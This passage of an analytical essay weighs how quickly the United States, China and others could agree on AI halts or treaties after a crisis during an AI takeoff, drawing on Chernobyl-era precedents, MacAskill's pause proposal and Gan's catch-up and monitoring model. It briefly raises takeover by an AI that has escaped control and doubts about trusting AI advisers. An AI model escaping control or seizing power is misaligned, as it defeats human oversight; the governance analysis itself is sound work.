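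Guest was right to doubt agreements led by other countries. Norway and Finland gathered many signatures in September, but not from the two countries that mattered most, the United States and China. He was less accurate about the most likely route to an agreement, which he expected to begin with the United States settling its position with its allies. Instead, the United States and China held their first AI dialogue of 2026 as part of trade negotiations.

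The Bristol estimate therefore looks too high for an agreement that governments start to negotiate only after a future shock. It could still be right if the recent forecasts are wrong, or if AI takes many years to change the economy after it has mastered research. Such a slow economic change would delay dependence on AI, but not a takeover by AI that had escaped.

### Four available intervals

States might have a month left if the shock came in the middle of a fast takeoff, or four years if it came well before a slow one. The table compares four kinds of measure. A *thin treaty*, like the conventions after Chernobyl, obliges states to warn each other and share information. In a *two-state halt*, the American and Chinese governments each order their own companies to stop the largest training runs. A *verified treaty* limits training and has inspectors check the limits. The entries are judgements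 based on the past cases and Guest's forecast, and they assume that no government able to block the measure wants to.

| Available interval | Security Council order | Thin treaty | Two-state halt | Verified treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Binding, but with little enforcement | No, though states could promise to follow a draft | Only if the text and the domestic powers are ready | No |
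| Six months | Binding, with new laws in a few countries | Barely | Yes, with few checks | No |
| Fifteen months | Binding, with new laws in many countries | Yes | Yes, with some inspection | Only if the text, inspectors and tools are ready at the start |
| Four years | Yes, though enforcement may still be uneven | Yes | Yes, if it holds that long | Perhaps signed, probably not yet working |

The first Chernobyl convention entered into force six months and one day after the explosion, so it would have missed a six-month limit by a day. The second took ten months. A Security Council order can also take longer than six months if members argue over it. The resolution on weapons of mass destruction, for example, took seven.

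The two-state halt has no close precedent, so its column is the least certain. The nearest case is probably the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958, which held for almost three years without a treaty.

Now suppose that the shock comes six months earlier and the point of no return stays where it was.

| Original interval | New interval | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Seven months | A thin treaty fits, and governments could organise a halt without having everything ready |
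| Six months | One year | A thin treaty fits easily, and inspectors could make some first visits under a halt |
| Fifteen months | Twenty-one months | A prepared verified treaty has a better chance, but an unprepared one still doesn't fit |
| Four years | Four and a half years | A verified treaty could be in force, though inspectors might only be starting |

Six more months would matter most when very little time is left. With one month left, they would let states reach a real agreement on warnings or a halt instead of a hurried order. With four years left, they would do little more than bring a signed treaty into force. Governments would gain just as much by responding six months faster, and they have more control over that than over the date of a disaster. An earlier shock would also usually involve weaker AI, so it might convince fewer people that anything worse was coming.

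### Why the averages might be too slow

Fear could shorten the talks by more than Guest allowed. Together, his adjustments took only about half a year off the historical average, even though he expected leaders to be more afraid than those in most of his cases. Diplomats who spent three years on an arms control treaty often had no reason to hurry, because neither side expected the world to be very different by the end. During a takeoff, both sides might expect the world to change a great deal in that time, which would give them a reason to agree sooner.

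The evidence that fear speeds up agreement is mixed. Frightened governments have written thin agreements and emergency orders very quickly. They have rarely moved as quickly to limit their own strategic technology, so we can't infer from the fast cases how much fear would speed up a verified treaty. Guest also noted that a worried government might choose to go slower to keep its options open while it learned which safety measures worked.

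The case for domestic orders is stronger. A government does not need a treaty to stop a data centre on its own territory, and Guest thought it at least 40 percent likely that his agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. The two presidents could give matching orders in the first week and let their diplomats write the permanent rules afterwards. Each government could watch the other's largest sites by satellite. Satellites can show that a site is using a lot of electricity, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

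This requires governments that can stop their own companies. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that each member prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly. Each government would have to show that it could find and stop a dangerous training run, or cut off customers' access to a dangerous model. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after only two states had ratified it, which could happen quickly if those two were the United States and China.

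States could agree on Miotti's text quickly, partly because it postpones some of the hardest work. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations, but members only promise to negotiate later over an agency to verify the ban and a procedure for independent inspections. The Pandemic Agreement has not opened for signature because of a similar postponement. Postponement might do less harm in a two-state halt, because the ban would already apply during the talks.

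AI might also help with the negotiations. Guest suggested that language models could find compromises that both sides would accept. Each delegation could ask its own model to compare hundreds of versions of a clause overnight. That would save drafting time, but drafting took only a small part of the five months after Chernobyl, and better software can't make ministers willing to meet. Asking an AI for advice on how to restrain AI is also awkward if the talks are being held because nobody is sure it can be trusted.

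### What could still slow the talks

A halt would depend on the relationship between the United States and China, which is fragile. After the Shenzhen summit, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of that relationship. Trump and Xi are due to discuss the tariff truce in Miami, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily disrupt their discussions about AI.

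The two governments did not use a single name for the technology in September, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A limit on training would need much more careful wording.

**Verification.** Guest expected little delay after signature because he thought officials would work out the inspections during years of talks. If fear cut the talks to three months, the engineers would lose most of that time, and the delay would come after signature instead.

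Inspectors would have to check research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to detect research that an agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues warn that some advances in AI would make reliable verification impossible, so a treaty agreed late might not work.

**The spread of algorithms.** Even a complete halt by the leading country would not keep its methods from reaching others. The economist Li Gan has modelled how quickly a rival could catch up. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed covers this distance in 18 months. The country behind it progresses in two ways:

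follower's monthly progress = its own research + 0.106 × the gap to the leader

The second part represents ideas that spread from the leader. The follower starts six months behind, a gap of 0.0585. At first, borrowed ideas add 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so about 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader halted, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because there is less to borrow as the gap narrows. At its initial rate, it would need less than eight.

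This gives the leader more time than its six-month lead suggests, but the amount depends heavily on the follower's computing power. If the follower had as much as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

Either side could gain by stalling. A country that is behind could agree to talks, persuade the leading country to pause training during them, and use the time to catch up. The leading country could send diplomats to long meetings while its companies kept training. Even if one government were sincere, the other would have trouble telling. If both countries paused on the same day, they would lose the easiest way to gain from delay, although a secret project could still benefit.

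### Stopping development to gain time to negotiate

Governments might be able to lengthen the time they have to reach agreements. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a way to do this in a note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States would promise to pause the development of its most advanced AI for one month when an *intelligence explosion*, his term for a huge acceleration in technological progress, was about to begin. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, guided by agreed technical and economic measures.

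During the month, the United States would hold a convention to write treaties on AI and the problems it might quickly cause, such as new weapons, armies that no longer need soldiers, and claims to resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models. MacAskill thought the United States would probably still have the final say, because he doubted that it would accept anything else.

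His best argument is that the pause would give every government the same date to act on, the day the panel announces its decision. Without that announcement, people might argue for months about whether a gradual takeoff had started. Leaders would also know more about the danger than they do now and could use better AI to think it through. If a month proved too short, they could extend it.

MacAskill admits that the plan works only at certain speeds. AI might advance too far before the delegates arrived if takeoff were very fast, and ordinary politics could cope if it were very slow. Starting the pause automatically could avoid the first problem, but only if governments had agreed to that beforehand. The United States would also need a lead of more than a month, and it might prefer to use the lead to win. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal the country's models,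 cut off its supplies or attack it, and that leaders might fear for their own power in an intelligence explosion.

The more basic weakness is that the pause is too short. In 1986, experts needed almost a month to draft two much narrower treaties, even though they started with working drafts. A one-month convention could not draft agreements on AI, weapons, space and democracy unless most of the texts already existed. Delegates would probably have to spend the month negotiating a longer pause.

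A pause also delays a takeoff by less than the pause's own length if companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. If all developers stop at the start of the 18-month takeoff and resume a year later, they restart with twice the research capacity and finish in 11.2 months. The takeoff then ends 23.2 months after it began instead of 18, so the one-year pause delays its end by only about five months. By the same arithmetic, MacAskill's one-month pause would delay the end by about eleven days.

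How much time a pause gains depends on when it begins. With three months of development left, a one-year halt would gain about ten and a half months, because developers would have little work left to speed up. But by then the AI would be far more dangerous to keep running. Governments would also have to stop the growth of computing power to get the full benefit of an early halt. Even if computing power kept growing, the halt would give researchers more time to work on safety before the next step, which may matter more than when development ends.

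Growing computing power also makes a long halt harder to maintain. The later a side cheats, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the time available to detect and answer a secret advance shrinks from 12 months at the start of the halt to 5.74 months after two years. Both sides must therefore spend more on monitoring to discourage cheating. After 18.9 months, the time available falls below 6.89 months, and the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

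If the cost of monitoring halved, the halt could last 31.8 months instead of 18.9, but if it doubled, the agreement would not be worth making. Verified safety research on both sides would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5. These figures come from one illustrative scenario in which Gan had to assume what each country would gain and lose, so the exact numbers mean little. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it is a problem for plans with very long pauses. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause from 2035 and start again in 2040. That five-year pause is much longer than any halt that lasts in Gan's examples.

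A temporary halt also needs a rule for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty had a 15-year limit, and a party could withdraw after six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Miotti's draft has nearly the same withdrawal clause. Six months was short for nuclear arms control, where new missiles take years to build, but it could be a large part of an AI takeoff. The notice would therefore give other states useful warning if the withdrawing state kept to the rules until the six months ended, but a state that was already cheating would give no notice.

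### When to act

People who study these time limits disagree about whether governments should agree before a shock, prepare for one, or act on their own.

If states agree beforehand, their talks use up none of the available interval. MacAskill considers immediate regulation the most convincing alternative to his own plan. He still prefers a later convention because people will understand the dangers better by then, but he wants the promise to pause in place first. Early agreement would help most if the interval were a month or less, because governments would then have time for little except measures they had already accepted. But the American government does not want such an agreement now, and unless something changes its mind, agreement will have to wait until the shock.

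Guest recommended preparing for a treaty rather than campaigning for one. By the count he used, about 100 people worked on the long-term governance of AI in 2023. He suggested that the equivalent of about eight of them work full-time on international safety agreements over the next two years, writing proposals and watching for an opportunity. A serious campaign would need 20 to 30 people, and he thought it sensible only if leaders began to show real interest. He considered ways of monitoring computing power the most valuable thing to develop.

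Guest's advice made sense when transformative AI seemed likely to be decades away. It is riskier if a takeoff could begin in 2027, because a shock might come before the monitoring tools exist. A finished treaty text could then save a few months of drafting, but the tools could still take another year. People who choose to wait should probably spend most of the time on inspection technology and the legal power to stop a training run, since both would also help with a halt without a treaty.

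Others, some with opposite aims, would rely on national action. Trump opposes global rules because he wants American companies to stay ahead, while some people who fear AI want governments to restrain companies at home because they think treaties are too slow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares an international halt with three other paths: a government-led American project, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. It favours building the ability to halt, which it calls an "off switch". A government would also need that ability for a two-state halt, so work on it would still be useful if diplomacy succeeded later.

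National restraint could start sooner than any treaty, but a country that stopped alone would have limited time before its rivals caught up, a year in Gan's main example. The United States could lengthen that time by keeping advanced chips from China, whose chipmakers US treasury secretary Scott Bessent thinks are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. But the same restrictions give China a reason to doubt that an American offer to stop together is sincere.
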